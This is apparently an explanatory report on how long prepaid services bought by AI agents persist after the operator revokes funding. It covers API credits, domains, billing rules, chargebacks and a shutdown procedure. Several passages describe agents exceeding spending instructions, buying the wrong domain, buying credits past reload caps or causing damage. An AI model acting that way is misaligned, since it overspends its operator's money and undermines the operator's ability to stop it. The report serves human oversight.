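# How long prepaid digital services keep working after their funding is cut

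## Prepaid services and how to measure how long they last

A prepaid digital service is one that a customer pays for before using it. Examples include language model credits, annual software licences, rented servers, discounted contracts for cloud machines and domain names registered for several years. Since the spring of 2026, some buyers have been AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent spends money that belongs to its operator, the person or company that runs it.

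The natural first step in stopping an agent is to cancel its card. This blocks new purchases, but anything the agent has already paid for keeps working until it runs out. Depending on what the agent bought, everything may stop by that evening, or a domain name may stay registered for years.

### The card, the key and the account

A *paying credential* is the card, virtual card or payment token that a seller charges. A payment token stands in for a card and works only within set limits. An *access credential* is whatever opens the service afterwards, such as a password, a login token or an API key (a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it may use the service). The *account holder* is the person or organisation that the provider recognises as entitled to manage and close the account. Someone who buys software for personal use holds both credentials, is also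 the account holder, and rarely needs to tell these apart. When an agent does the buying, one party may hold the paying credential, another may hold the access credential, and a third may be the account holder.

Lahtinen (2026), in *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe*, describes one such purchase. The agent uses Stripe Projects, a command-line tool through which the payments company Stripe opens accounts at other companies and pays them. The agent requests a database from the company Prisma, which sends back a connection string, a web address with a password in it. The database starts on a free plan. If the agent moves it to a paid one, Prisma charges a token backed by the developer's card, and Stripe enforces the token's spending limit. The connection string is stored separately from the token. Stripe keeps one copy on its servers, and the developer's machine holds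 an encrypted copy and a plain-text file for local work. The Prisma account belongs to the email address behind the Stripe account.

In a company, a finance manager may control the card, an engineer the account, and the agent the connection string. If the finance manager cancels the card, the password in the connection string still works the next day. Removing the database immediately invalidates its passwords, but the paid plan continues until someone downgrades it, so an operator can cut off the agent and still be charged.

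Software platforms that buy services for their own customers can split the roles more formally. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* describes an arrangement in which the platform's payment method can cover the bill while the customer's Stripe account owns the project, credentials and usage records. The provider owns the underlying machines.

*Revocation* means disabling the paying credential so that new charges fail. Charges already settled are unaffected. The issuer of a Stripe token can revoke it at any time. Stripe then notifies the seller, which can no longer charge the token and decides what to do about the service. A token can also stop working without being revoked, because it has a maximum amount and an expiry time, both listed in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*.

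Other steps go further than revocation, and different people can take them. A *payment reversal* returns money already paid, through a refund or card dispute. In a *suspension*, the provider blocks use of an account but keeps its contents for a time. *Account closure* ends the account and all access through it.

### Balances, fixed terms and entitlements

Whether a service survives revocation depends on what the money bought. A *prepaid balance* is money or credits held in an account and drawn down by use. Language model credits are the usual example. Each request uses some of them, and requests fail when they run out. Requests also fail when an account reaches a spending limit, so the two cases are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Spend limits* lists separate error codes for them. A customer who has hit a monthly limit can raise it or wait for it to reset, but an empty balance needs new credits.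 An operator who sees an agent's requests fail should check which error came back, because traffic that stopped at a limit may start again on the first of the month.

Some balances don't come from a card, so revoking a card has no effect on them. When Cloudflare, which hosts websites and sells domain names, opened its services to agents, it also offered $100,000 in credits to new companies that incorporate through a Stripe service.

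A *fixed term* is a period of service that runs to a set date regardless of use, such as an annual software plan or a server paid up to the end of the quarter. Many products mix the two forms. Prisma's $49 plan buys a month of service with ten million queries included, and Prisma charges further queries to the same token. After the token is revoked, the month already paid for remains, but Prisma can no longer collect for the extra queries. An operator in that position would have to ask Prisma whether it slows the database down, switches it off or lets the debt grow.

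An *entitlement* is a right to a price or a name, and it does nothing until someone attaches another service to it. For instance, a *reservation* is a commitment of one or more years to a cloud provider that lowers the price of matching machines, so it has no effect when none are running. A domain name is also an entitlement. The *registrar* sells the name and manages it for the customer, while the *registry* keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com. Together they can keep a name registered for years, but visitors will find a website there only if the name points to a working server. Entitlements usually have a term as well, but the end date on the invoice isn't necessarily the date on which the agent loses something useful.

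### How an agent comes to buy them

Until recently, a person had to open the account, enter the card number and copy the API key to wherever the program needed it. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents could do most of this through Stripe Projects, using a protocol it had designed with Stripe. In the demonstration, an agent started with no Cloudflare account and finished with an account, an API token, a domain name and a running application.

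The protocol begins with discovery, in which the agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services. The agent then chooses from it based on the user's request. The user does not need to know what is on sale or who sells it.

The next step is authorisation. The user has already signed in to Stripe, which confirms their identity to Cloudflare. If Cloudflare has no account under the user's email address, it creates one and returns credentials that the agent can use. If an account exists, the user sees a standard permission screen and grants access to it.

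Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token with the request, so the agent never receives a card number. Cloudflare can use the token for one-off purchases, subscriptions and metered use. Cloudflare says the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider by default.

That cap applies to each provider separately, so total spending can exceed it. In Stripe's example, a customer who sets a general limit of $100 and uses three providers can be charged $300. The cap also renews every month. Over six months, those three providers could charge $1,800, and if the agent spent that money on long prepaid terms and balances that run down slowly, much of it could still be paying for services on the day of revocation. The default cap is uncertain. Kernel, which sells browser services to agents through the same tool, says it is "often $50", and Stripe's guide gives no figure. An operator should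 check the limit in force, or set one, before relying on it.

More important for persistence, the cap restricts purchases by price, regardless of how long they last. It blocks Kernel's $200 monthly plan under either default but easily allows a cheap domain name registered for several years.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*, published in May 2026, lists four steps that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether the agent's code goes into the main version of the project. Stripe's *projects billing* requires a payment method before anyone can start a paid plan, but this setup happens only once. Stripe's guide advises users to sign in, link their provider accounts and add a payment method before the agent's session starts, so that no browser windows interrupt it. Stripe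 also lists, among the tool's options for scripts and agents, a setting that accepts a provider's terms without a prompt. A user who follows this advice has signed in and set up payment before the agent buys anything, and the spending limit is then the main check on each purchase.

Mistakes get through such a check. InfoQ reports that a viewer of Cloudflare's video noticed that the user asked for superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. InfoQ also quotes a developer, Patrick Hughes, who says that domains and subscriptions bought this way "do not unwind". Some payments can be reversed and any account can be closed, so this is too strong as a general rule, but it is accurate about revocation, which does not undo purchases already made.

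The range of services has grown quickly. A few weeks after the launch, Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* listed 49 providers and announced separate spending limits for each. Stripe now lists more than 60, including hosting companies, domain name sellers and several AI services. In July Stripe was still calling the tool a developer preview whose commands might change. When InfoQ wrote, the large cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google had not joined and required a person to open an account, so an agent that bought a reservation from one of them would have been using an account someone had opened for it.

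Stripe is also no longer the only possible route. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to take the same role, and Stripe is testing an interface that lets selected platforms buy services for their customers. Stripe tells those platforms to get a user's approval before every paid step. This is stricter than a monthly limit, but it depends on the platform to carry it out. An operator's list of purchases from one payment company may therefore be incomplete.

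Cloudflare also plans to give AI agents wallets that hold a prepaid balance. The owner puts money into a main wallet and moves some of it to a smaller one, which the agent spends from with an API key, subject to caps and a list of approved merchants (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls*, 2026). The wallets will hold stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Cancelling the bank card that funded a wallet would leave the coins in it, so the operator would have to disable the wallet's key or withdraw the money to stop the agent from spending. In August, Cloudflare was only letting customers reserve names for the wallets. On 30 September, it opened a closed test in the United States of a system that charges agents a small stablecoin fee each time they use a service (Grigera Naón, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses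 charge AI agents*, 2026). Because each fee buys a single use, only the unspent money would remain available after funding is cut.

### Effective persistence

*Effective persistence* is the time from revocation until a purchase stops doing the job that the agent bought it for. Call it T and count it in days. For a prepaid balance,

T = min(B/r, E)

where B is the balance on the day of revocation, r is the amount the agent spends per day, and E is the number of days until the credits expire. Whichever limit comes first ends the service. If spending is uneven, B/r gives way to a count of the days until total spending since revocation reaches B. If the agent spends nothing, only expiry matters, and credits that never expire have no end date at all.

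An operator can usually look up the balance B and the expiry date E but has to guess the spending rate r from past use. An agent that spends half as fast lasts twice as long, up to the expiry date. Past use is a poor guide when the agent's workload has just changed, as it may well have if somebody has decided to shut it down, so E is safer to use for planning.

For a fixed term the calculation is simpler:

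T = D

where D is the number of days left in the period already paid for. Suppose an agent buys an annual plan on 1 March and the operator revokes the card on 1 June. The plan has 273 days to run. Had the operator acted on 2 March, it would have had 364. Quick revocation saves money on later purchases, but it does nothing to shorten a term that has already begun.

At the end of the term, the provider tries to renew the service and the charge fails. The provider decides what happens next. Stripe tells developers to treat a spending limit as "an authorization limit, not a lifecycle policy", and not to assume that reaching it either deletes a service or keeps it available. The same caution makes sense for a revoked card. Any grace period the provider allows after a failed renewal counts toward T.

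Most useful things have several parts, and they stop when the first necessary part stops:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

A website needs a domain name and a server. If the name is paid for four more years and the server only until the end of the month, the website lasts until the end of the month. Shutting off any one necessary part stops the website, so the operator can choose a part that somebody can shut off today. If either of two servers could run the site, the pair lasts as long as the longer-lasting server, and the operator has to shut off both. The domain name also outlasts the website, and whoever controls it can point it at a new server later. A full list therefore needs to show how long the whole service will last and how long each reusable part will last.

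These figures all assume that nobody ends the service early. A card dispute, a closed account or a replaced access credential can end it sooner, but only if the change takes effect at the provider. Stripe warns that disconnecting a provider removes Stripe's record of the connection but may leave the provider's own tokens valid. Even after removing a service, Stripe says, users should confirm with the provider that the old credentials no longer work. Prisma cancels them immediately, but other companies may not. The measurement therefore ends when the old key stops working, which can be after the service disappears from a dashboard.

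### Why duration is only half of the measure

The number of days a prepaid service lasts doesn't show how much an agent can do in that time. A prepaid balance limits the total work, and how long it lasts depends on how fast the agent uses it. For example, $100 of credits buys roughly the same number of requests whether the agent spends them in an afternoon or over a year. A fixed term sets the end date, and the total work depends on how heavily the agent uses the service before then. A server with 30 days left can sit idle or run at full load the whole time.

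Prisma's plans rank differently by how long they last and by how much an agent could do with them next week. The $129 plan includes 50 million queries in each billing cycle, but revocation puts its renewal in doubt within a month or so. The free plan has no charge that could fail, so it continues after revocation, but it allows only 200,000 operations.

Multiplying days by capacity to get a single score would hide this difference. It would also give an unattached domain name a score of zero, even though the name may outlast everything else in the account. An operator needs the capacity figure to decide what to shut off in the first hour, and the duration figure to decide what must stay on the list after everyone has stopped thinking about the incident.

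## Revoking a payment method, reversing a payment and closing an account

"Cutting off" an agent can mean revoking a payment credential, reversing a payment, revoking an access credential or closing the account. These actions stop different things, and often different people have to take them.

| Act | What stops | How fast | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the paying credential | New charges to that card or token | Usually within minutes | The cardholder, the card issuer or the platform that issued the token |
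| Reversing a payment | The seller's claim to the money, and the service only if the provider withdraws it | Up to 90 days for a US credit card dispute | The seller (refund) or the cardholder through the issuer (dispute) |
| Revoking an access credential | Use of the service through that key or login | Immediately at Prisma; other providers may differ | Anyone with administrator rights on the account, or the provider |
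| Closing the account | All access through the account, and its renewals | On the closing date | The account holder or the provider |

Revocation is fast because the operator deals only with the card issuer or the token platform, but it only makes the issuer refuse later charges. The seller keeps the money it has already received and still owes the buyer the service. When an agent pays by card, the seller first asks the issuer to approve the charge. The charge settles when the money reaches the seller, usually a day or more later. A charge that the issuer approved just before revocation will usually still settle, so a late entry on the statement doesn't necessarily mean that the revocation failed.

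The operator revokes an access credential through the provider, without involving the bank. Deleting a key cuts off whoever was using it. If the agent also has an administrator's login, it can create a new key, so the operator should change that password and end any open sessions before deleting keys.

Closing an account is the most complete of the three steps, but it may not stop every service. Under the Customer Agreement of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a customer can close an account at any time by giving notice. AWS keeps the customer's files for the next 30 days, but the customer can retrieve them only after paying everything owed. AWS also charges for any use of its services after the closing date. An operator should therefore shut down running machines and check that they have stopped before closing the account.

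### When revocation does not stop new charges

An AWS account must have a valid payment method and can have several. If AWS has trouble charging the default method, its agreement lets it charge any other valid one on the account. So if an operator revokes an agent's virtual card, AWS may charge the next bill to the company's main card. To prevent this, the operator has to remove the other payment methods or stop the use that creates the charges. Removing a card doesn't cancel the debt, and AWS can add interest of 1.5% a month to late payments.

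Replacing a card can also fail to stop payments, because the card networks run updater services that give merchants the new number when a bank reissues a card. Visa Account Updater and Mastercard's Automatic Billing Updater are meant to keep subscriptions from failing when a card expires or its owner loses it. The bank that issued the card sends the new number to the network. A few days before billing, a participating merchant asks through its own bank whether the stored card has changed, and Visa sends back the update.

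Visa includes lost and stolen cards among the changes it passes on. USSFCU, an American credit union, enrols all its consumer and business debit cards automatically and shares a new number within two business days, according to its *Visa Account Updater FAQ*. Visa says participation is highest in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Italy and Greece.

In American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers*, Chase customers describe reporting a fraudulent charge, getting a new card and soon finding another fraudulent charge on it. These few complaints, from Reddit and personal newsletters, don't show how common the problem is, but they are consistent with how the updaters work. Visa lets a bank block updates to a chosen merchant, but the merchant can still charge any number it already has unless the bank also places a stop payment order.

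Banks differ in which cards they exclude from the updater. KeyPoint, another credit union, excludes cards it replaces because of reported fraud and lets members opt out one card number at a time (*Visa Account Updater*). Several Bank of America customers told others that the bank offers no opt-out for its Visa cards. An exclusion for fraud may not help an operator anyway, because a bank may not record an agent's overspending as fraud. It is safer to ask the bank to close the card without replacing it, because the updater then sends merchants a closed-account notice. An operator who needs a new card should ask the issuer to opt the old one out before reissuing it.

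### The case for disputing the charges

A cardholder can dispute an agent's charges, but this ends the service the agent bought only if the time limit for disputes is still open, the purchase was unauthorised or is disputable on some other ground, and the provider withdraws the service when it loses the money.

The time limits depend on the law and the kind of claim. In the United States, under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a credit card issuer must receive the consumer's written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the claim within two complete billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. The consumer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. For debit cards the period is also 60 days, but the notice may be oral, according to Consumer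 Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*.

A credit cardholder's protection against unauthorised use comes from a separate rule, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, and is not subject to the 60-day limit. The rule also lets a consumer raise a complaint about a purchase against the card issuer if the seller has failed to resolve it. The consumer must first have tried in good faith to settle it with the seller, and the claim covers only money still owed on the card. With some exceptions, the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of the cardholder's address. State law determines where an online purchase took place.

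In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires a payer to report an unauthorised payment without undue delay and within 13 months of the debit. It also gives the payer eight weeks to reclaim an authorised payment that the seller initiated, if the payer had not agreed to the exact amount and the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. A business can agree to different terms with its bank. A new Payment Services Regulation is coming, so operators should check these limits again when it applies.

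The card networks' contracts further limit how long a buyer has to dispute a payment. Adyen's *Dispute timeframes* puts the general maximum at 120 days, and at 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases where the buyer expects delivery later, such as pre-orders and travel. In 2021, according to Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, customers of an insolvent merchant had 120 days from the last date they expected the service, up to 540 days after the payment. Even 540 days is far shorter than a five-year domain registration.

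In the previous section's example, an agent buys an annual plan on 1 March and the operator discovers it on 1 June. If the first statement went out on 31 March, the American billing-error period would have ended on 30 May. A 120-day network limit that started on the day of purchase would run until 29 June. In the EU, the eight-week refund period would have ended in April, but the operator could still report an unauthorised payment.

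### Whether an agent's purchase was authorised

An operator who meets the deadline still has to explain why the purchase is disputable, which is harder if the operator gave the agent the card. Under the CFPB rule, use of a credit card is unauthorised if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The official commentary says that if a cardholder lets a relative or coworker make purchases with the card and that person exceeds the authority given, the cardholder is liable for the charges, unless the cardholder has told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

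The rule for debit cards is similar. Under the text in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, transfers by someone who got the means of access from the consumer don't count as unauthorized until the consumer notifies the bank.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same principle to software. It considers it largely settled that, between a customer and a bank, a customer who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows, unless the customer had already told the bank of a revocation or the bank had breached its own security procedures. Goodwin cites no court decision about an AI agent, so this is a prediction, although the wording of the rules supports it.

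An operator would probably weaken their case by objecting that the rules speak of a "person" and an agent is only a program, because if the agent is a tool, the purchase looks even more like the cardholder's own. The operator could also object that an agent using a Stripe token never receives the card number, but a token backed by a debit card arguably counts as an access device. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* extends that term beyond cards to other means of starting a transfer from a consumer's account.

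Suppose an operator gives an agent a payment token with a $100 limit and tells it to spend at most $50 on API credits, but the agent spends $90 on a server. The bank sees a valid token and a charge within its limit, while the $50 instruction exists only in the operator's conversation with the agent. On Goodwin's reading, the operator owes the $90. If the operator had phoned the issuer an hour earlier to withdraw the agent's authority, the same charge would have been unauthorised.

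Notice therefore protects the operator against later charges but not earlier ones. The operator can give notice by telephone, in person or in writing. Freezing a virtual card in an app may not count as notice that the agent has lost its authority, so the operator should also tell the issuer explicitly and note the time.

The operator has a better case if the agent never had permission to use the card, for instance if it found the number in a file. The same is true if an outsider took control of the agent, because the American commentary treats transactions initiated through fraud as unauthorised. Both cases depend on evidence. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* raises the question of who could show what a company had approved if its agent pays after someone has altered its instructions. Without a record of the original instructions, the company would struggle to distinguish fraud from ordinary overspending.

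American consumers can dispute a credit card charge, even one they authorised, if they did not accept the service or the seller did not deliver it as agreed. But a prepaid digital service often arrives within seconds, exactly as the agent ordered it. The rule doesn't cover complaints about the quality of something the consumer accepted, and it mentions acceptance by the consumer's "designee", which might include an agent. In the superseal.cc example, the agent made the mistake and the registrar delivered the name requested, so a claim of non-delivery would be inaccurate.

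Some weak claims will succeed anyway. Goodwin warns merchants that dissatisfied customers have an incentive to claim a delivery failure when they simply regret the purchase, and that the merchant usually bears the loss. A customer may recover money this way, but an operator planning a shutdown can't count on a weak claim succeeding.

Companies have fewer rights than consumers. The American limits on liability for unauthorised card use cover organisations, but an issuer and an organisation with ten or more employee cards can agree on other terms. Only consumers can use the billing-error procedure or raise a seller's failures against the issuer. Goodwin notes that a bank transfer by a company's agent generally binds the company if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment.

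European law produces a similar result in a different way. PSD2 requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, so the payer must confirm their identity in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. Mekkaoui argues in *Chargebacks* that this largely blocks fraud claims on authenticated payments and leaves disputes about what a genuine customer intended. An operator who authenticated the agent's payment arrangement will have trouble claiming that the agent's purchases were fraudulent. The eight-week refund may suit overspending better, because it depends on whether the payer could reasonably have expected the amount. However, it covers only payments that the seller initiated for an amount the payer had not agreed to.

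### New rules for purchases by agents

Lawmakers have so far left payments by agents mostly to general law. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* found that existing American state laws and the main federal proposals were not specifically aimed at them. The card networks have moved faster. Visa released a framework on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin says Visa requires a platform that lets agents pay to register with the network, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce spending controls that match those instructions and keep records. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance.

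These rules govern platforms' conduct but don't give an operator a right to its money back. They may still help in a claim against the platform. Goodwin points out that a platform can comply with the network's rules and still face a customer's claim for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority given. An operator whose platform ignored a clear spending limit may have a stronger case against the platform than in a dispute through its bank.

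It is hard in practice for any party to prove what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this with digitally signed records, one containing the user's instructions and another confirming the specific purchase. In the $90 example, a signed instruction would show that the agent had disobeyed, but it wouldn't by itself shift the loss to the bank.

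American Express has gone further and promised to cover some mistakes. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the plan applies to registered agents that have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. Vague instructions, such as to buy the "best" product, may leave the customer without cover. As of October 2026, the company had not published the full terms, and its system for recording instructions had no live integrations, so operators couldn't yet rely on the plan.

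Some banks prefer to stop a purchase before there is anything to dispute. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that JPMorgan Chase has been blocking AI agents when customers share their card details with them. Executives at other large banks told Mint that identifying the agents is difficult or impossible for them.

### Whether a dispute ends the service

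Even a successful bank dispute doesn't revoke the agent's keys, so the agent loses access only if the provider withdraws the service. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* provides for removing credits equal to the disputed amount, AWS may suspend an account for non-payment, and registrars have their own policies.

Disputing a payment can recover money, but it is a poor way to stop an agent quickly. If the provider waits for the outcome before ending the service, a 90-day dispute can outlast a server that the agent rented for a month. The operator could win the dispute and recover the full price after the agent had used the whole service.

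### When the operator is not the account holder

The person who pays for a service may not be its account holder. A contractor may have opened the account, or the agent may have used an email address that the operator doesn't control. The cardholder can still revoke the card and raise a dispute, because those rights come with the card. To delete keys or close the account, the operator needs help from the account holder or the provider.

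Contacting the account holder is usually quicker. AWS holds its customer responsible for all activity under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it. It also requires the customer to suspend an end user's access immediately after learning that the user has caused a breach of the agreement. A contractor that holds the account therefore has its own reasons to act on a clear message from the operator. If the account uses a company email address, the company may be able to recover the login.

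If the account holder is unknown or unwilling to act, the operator can report the problem to the provider. AWS may suspend a customer's access immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS or others to liability. The suspension clause sets no deadline for AWS to decide. AWS may also end the agreement to comply with the law or a government request, so an operator that can obtain a court order has another, slower route.

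A provider has good reason to be careful with such reports, since an attacker could send one to take down somebody else's account. The operator should include the account number from the invoice and the date and amount of each charge, which help AWS identify the account. The report should also include evidence of what the agent is doing, because evidence of harm gives AWS grounds to suspend the account.

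### The order in which to take the steps

An operator who controls both the card and the account should usually work in this order:

1. Revoke the paying credential and tell the issuer that the agent no longer has authority to use it. This takes minutes, and it prevents the agent from buying a replacement for each service that the operator shuts off. The operator should remove backup payment methods and deal with the card updater at the same time.
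2. Revoke the access credentials, starting with administrator logins. Until this is done, the agent can use everything it has already bought. If a different person controls the account, both people should be ready before the first step, so that the gap is short.
3. Save the invoices, instructions and logs, ask the seller for any refund, shut down running services and then close the account. Closing it earlier could destroy evidence or leave it out of reach behind an unpaid bill.
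4. Dispute the charges that the seller won't refund and for which there are honest grounds. This comes last because it is slow, and because a provider that responds by suspending the account may lock the operator out of the logs and controls needed for the other steps.

If the agent is causing damage, the operator should revoke the access credentials first, since another $100 charge matters less than a server that is attacking someone. If a dispute deadline is a few days away, the operator should save the evidence and file before closing the account. A company that runs its own systems in the same account may decide to keep it open, but must then find and remove every key, login and service that the agent created. An operator who isn't the account holder should still revoke the card first, then contact the account holder and the provider the same day, and start any valid dispute without waiting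 for their answers.

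## Prepaid API credits

API credits are a prepaid balance that pays for a program's requests to a language model. Their use is narrow. According to Google's *Billing*, for example, credits for Gemini models can't pay for other Google cloud services. But an AI agent may need API credits to keep running, because at each step it sends its instructions and latest results to a model and acts on the answer. If it pays for that model from a prepaid balance, it stops when the balance runs out, even if its servers and domain names are paid for years ahead.

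### How a balance rises and falls

New API accounts at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are prepaid, with a minimum purchase of $5. Each request lowers the balance by an amount that depends on the model and how much text it reads and writes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doesn't charge for failed requests, according to its page *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, but it does charge for a request that would have succeeded if the customer's program hadn't disconnected.

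All three companies also offer automatic reload. The customer chooses a threshold, and when the balance falls to it, the provider charges the stored payment method. OpenAI and Anthropic bring the balance back up to a target the customer has set, while Google adds an amount the customer has chosen. OpenAI turns automatic reload on by default when a customer sets up billing. If the threshold is $100 and the target is $500, the balance could be almost anywhere between the two when an operator revokes the card. An agent that spends $5 a day would then have between 20 and 100 days left.

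OpenAI and Google let customers cap the monthly total of automatic reloads, but manual purchases don't count toward the cap. An agent with permission to manage billing could therefore keep buying credits manually after automatic reloads reach the cap.

Once the operator revokes the card, the next reload fails. OpenAI then emails the customer, and requests continue until the credits run out. The operator should still turn automatic reload off, in case the provider can charge through a backup card or a card updater. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), the customer's permission for these charges lasts until the customer opts out.

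When a prepaid balance reaches zero, OpenAI rejects requests with the error code credit_balance_exhausted, and Google stops every API key in every project that shares the billing account. Both companies take time to process usage, so an agent can push the balance below zero before the cutoff. They deduct the shortfall from the next purchase. OpenAI warns customers not to rely on the balance as "an instantaneous spending cutoff".

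Google's *Supplemental Paid Credit Terms* say that when a customer's credits run out, Google may either suspend the service or bill the customer for further use. Google's billing guide describes only suspension, so an operator should expect that, but the contract doesn't guarantee it.

### Expiry, refunds and transfers

Resellers also take prepayment. OpenRouter sells access to models from many companies through one account. APIYI, a smaller reseller, changed its expiry rule in August (APIYI, 2026). The table compares their terms with those of the three model companies as of November 2026.

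| Seller | When purchased credits expire | Refunds of unspent credits | What can end them sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After one year, or 180 days if bought in Japan after 13 November 2026 | Only for certain errors or where law or contract requires | A payment dispute or refund |
| Anthropic | After one year, with no extension | None | Closing the account |
| Google | After 12 months | When an account switches to paying after use | Closing the billing account |
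| OpenRouter | OpenRouter may expire them after one year | Within 24 hours, except for cryptocurrency payments | Deleting the account |
| APIYI | 365 days after the latest top-up | Within 30 days of a top-up | A refund |

Expiry normally runs from each purchase, so one account can hold credits with several end dates. At APIYI, however, any new top-up gives the whole balance another 365 days, so the expiry date listed in the account is more reliable than one worked out from the first invoice. Credits bought from Runware, which runs AI models for its customers, never expire, according to the company's *Do credits or funds expire?*

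OpenAI customers may get no warning before their credits expire. In *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, two customers report losing more than $1,000 each. One participant quotes OpenAI support as saying that the company doesn't notify customers beforehand. Another says credits last until the end of the month in which their one-year term ends, which could add up to 30 days.

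The providers also limit how much credit a customer can hold. OpenAI sets the maximum by "trust tier", a rank based on the account's past usage and payments, and Google allows at most $5,000. An agent that buys through Stripe under a limit of $100 a month would take years to reach Google's maximum. If credits expired after a year, its balance could never get much above $1,200, because the oldest credits would expire as it bought new ones.

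OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to transfer credits. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), a customer who tries to sell credits or give them away can lose both the credits and the account. This prevents an agent from moving its balance to an account that the operator can't reach. But someone else can still spend the balance with a copy of the agent's API key, so the operator has to disable the key, not just delete the agent's copy.

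### Credits attached to a Claude subscription

Anthropic sells individual subscribers separate credits that let them keep working after they reach their plan's limits. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, credits bought on or after 7 December 2026 generally expire after 12 months, while those bought earlier never expire. All of these credits work only with an active paid plan.

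After revocation, the subscriber can use these credits until the paid plan ends. The balance then stays on the account, and if someone restarts the plan with another card, any unexpired credits should work again. An operator who wants to prevent this can delete the account, which forfeits the credits.

Some Claude plans also include monthly API credits, which Anthropic applies before any credits the customer has bought. Unused monthly credits expire at the end of each billing cycle, but an active plan adds new ones every month, so an agent may still be able to send requests after the purchased credits run out.

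### Why credits bought in Japan expire sooner

OpenAI gives no reason for its 180-day rule, but Japanese payments law may be the reason. Japanese Law Translation's *Payment Services Act* (2009) defines a "prepaid payment instrument" roughly as a recorded amount that a customer pays for in advance and can spend on goods or services from the issuer. API credits seem to fit this definition.

The Payment Services Act requires an issuer whose unused balance exceeds a threshold to notify the government and deposit at least half of that balance with an official depository. The issuer measures the balance on 31 March and 30 September each year. Pokepay's *Detailed Information About the Payment Services Act* puts the threshold at 10 million yen for credits that customers can spend only with the issuer.

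These rules don't apply to credits that expire within a period set by government order, which is six months from purchase according to Monolith Law, a Japanese law firm. Any six months contain at least 181 days, so credits that last 180 days always qualify for the exemption, while those that last a year don't. OpenAI probably chose 180 days for this reason, in which case a law meant to protect customers' prepaid money has led it to make the credits expire sooner.

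The Act also exempts credits intended only for commercial transactions. The exemption wouldn't cover a service sold to individuals as well as companies, but it might cover Google, which sells its credits only for business or professional use.

### How long $500 lasts

Suppose an agent buys $500 of credits on the day the operator revokes the card, and the credits expire after one year. At $5 a day, they last 100 days. At $1 a day, they expire after 365 days with $135 unspent. The agent uses up the credits before they expire only if it spends more than about $1.37 a day ($500/365).

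Under OpenAI's new rule, credits bought in Japan expire after 180 days, so an agent with $500 in credits has to spend about $2.78 a day to use them all. An agent that spends $5 a day still runs for 100 days, while one that spends $1 a day runs for 180 days and loses the remaining $320.

Separate purchases complicate the calculation because each has its own expiry date. Suppose the $500 came from two purchases, $300 on 1 March 2026 and $200 on 1 September 2026, and the operator revokes the card on 1 October 2026 with all of it unspent. The agent spends $1 a day, and the provider deducts from the oldest credits first. By 1 March 2027 the agent has spent $151, and the other $149 of the first purchase expires. The second purchase then lasts until 1 September 2027, when its last $16 expires. The agent runs for 335 days in total, 184 days longer than an operator would expect from the first expiry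 date alone.

### Prices, rate limits and retired models

The amount of work a prepaid balance covers depends on the price of each request. If an agent makes n requests a day at an average price of p dollars each, it spends np dollars a day. A balance of B dollars then pays for B/p requests and lasts B/(np) days, unless it expires first.

For example, the agent that spends $5 a day might be making 100 requests at five cents each, so $500 buys 10,000 requests. If it switches to a model that costs one cent per request, it spends $1 a day and makes 36,500 requests in the year before the credits expire. The remaining $135 expires unused, but the agent gets more than three times as many answers. Whether it gets more done depends on how well the cheaper model does the job.

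Prepaid credits last longer if the provider cuts its prices and run out sooner if it raises them. Anthropic may update its prices, so buying credits doesn't lock in the price on the day of purchase. An operator who estimates the remaining time from last month's spending should check whether the agent has since changed models or the provider has changed its prices.

Rate limits restrict how quickly an agent can spend, so they can make even a large balance last longer. But they may loosen over time. Google caps a new paid account at $250 of use a month. The cap rises to $2,000 once the account has paid $100 and three days have passed since its first payment, and to at least $20,000 once it has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed.

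Suppose a new account buys $5,000 of Gemini credits on 1 June and the operator revokes the card the next day. If Google counts the money already paid, the agent can spend up to $2,000 in June and the remaining $3,000 in July. The operator could learn little from the agent's first two days of spending about how fast it could spend a month later.

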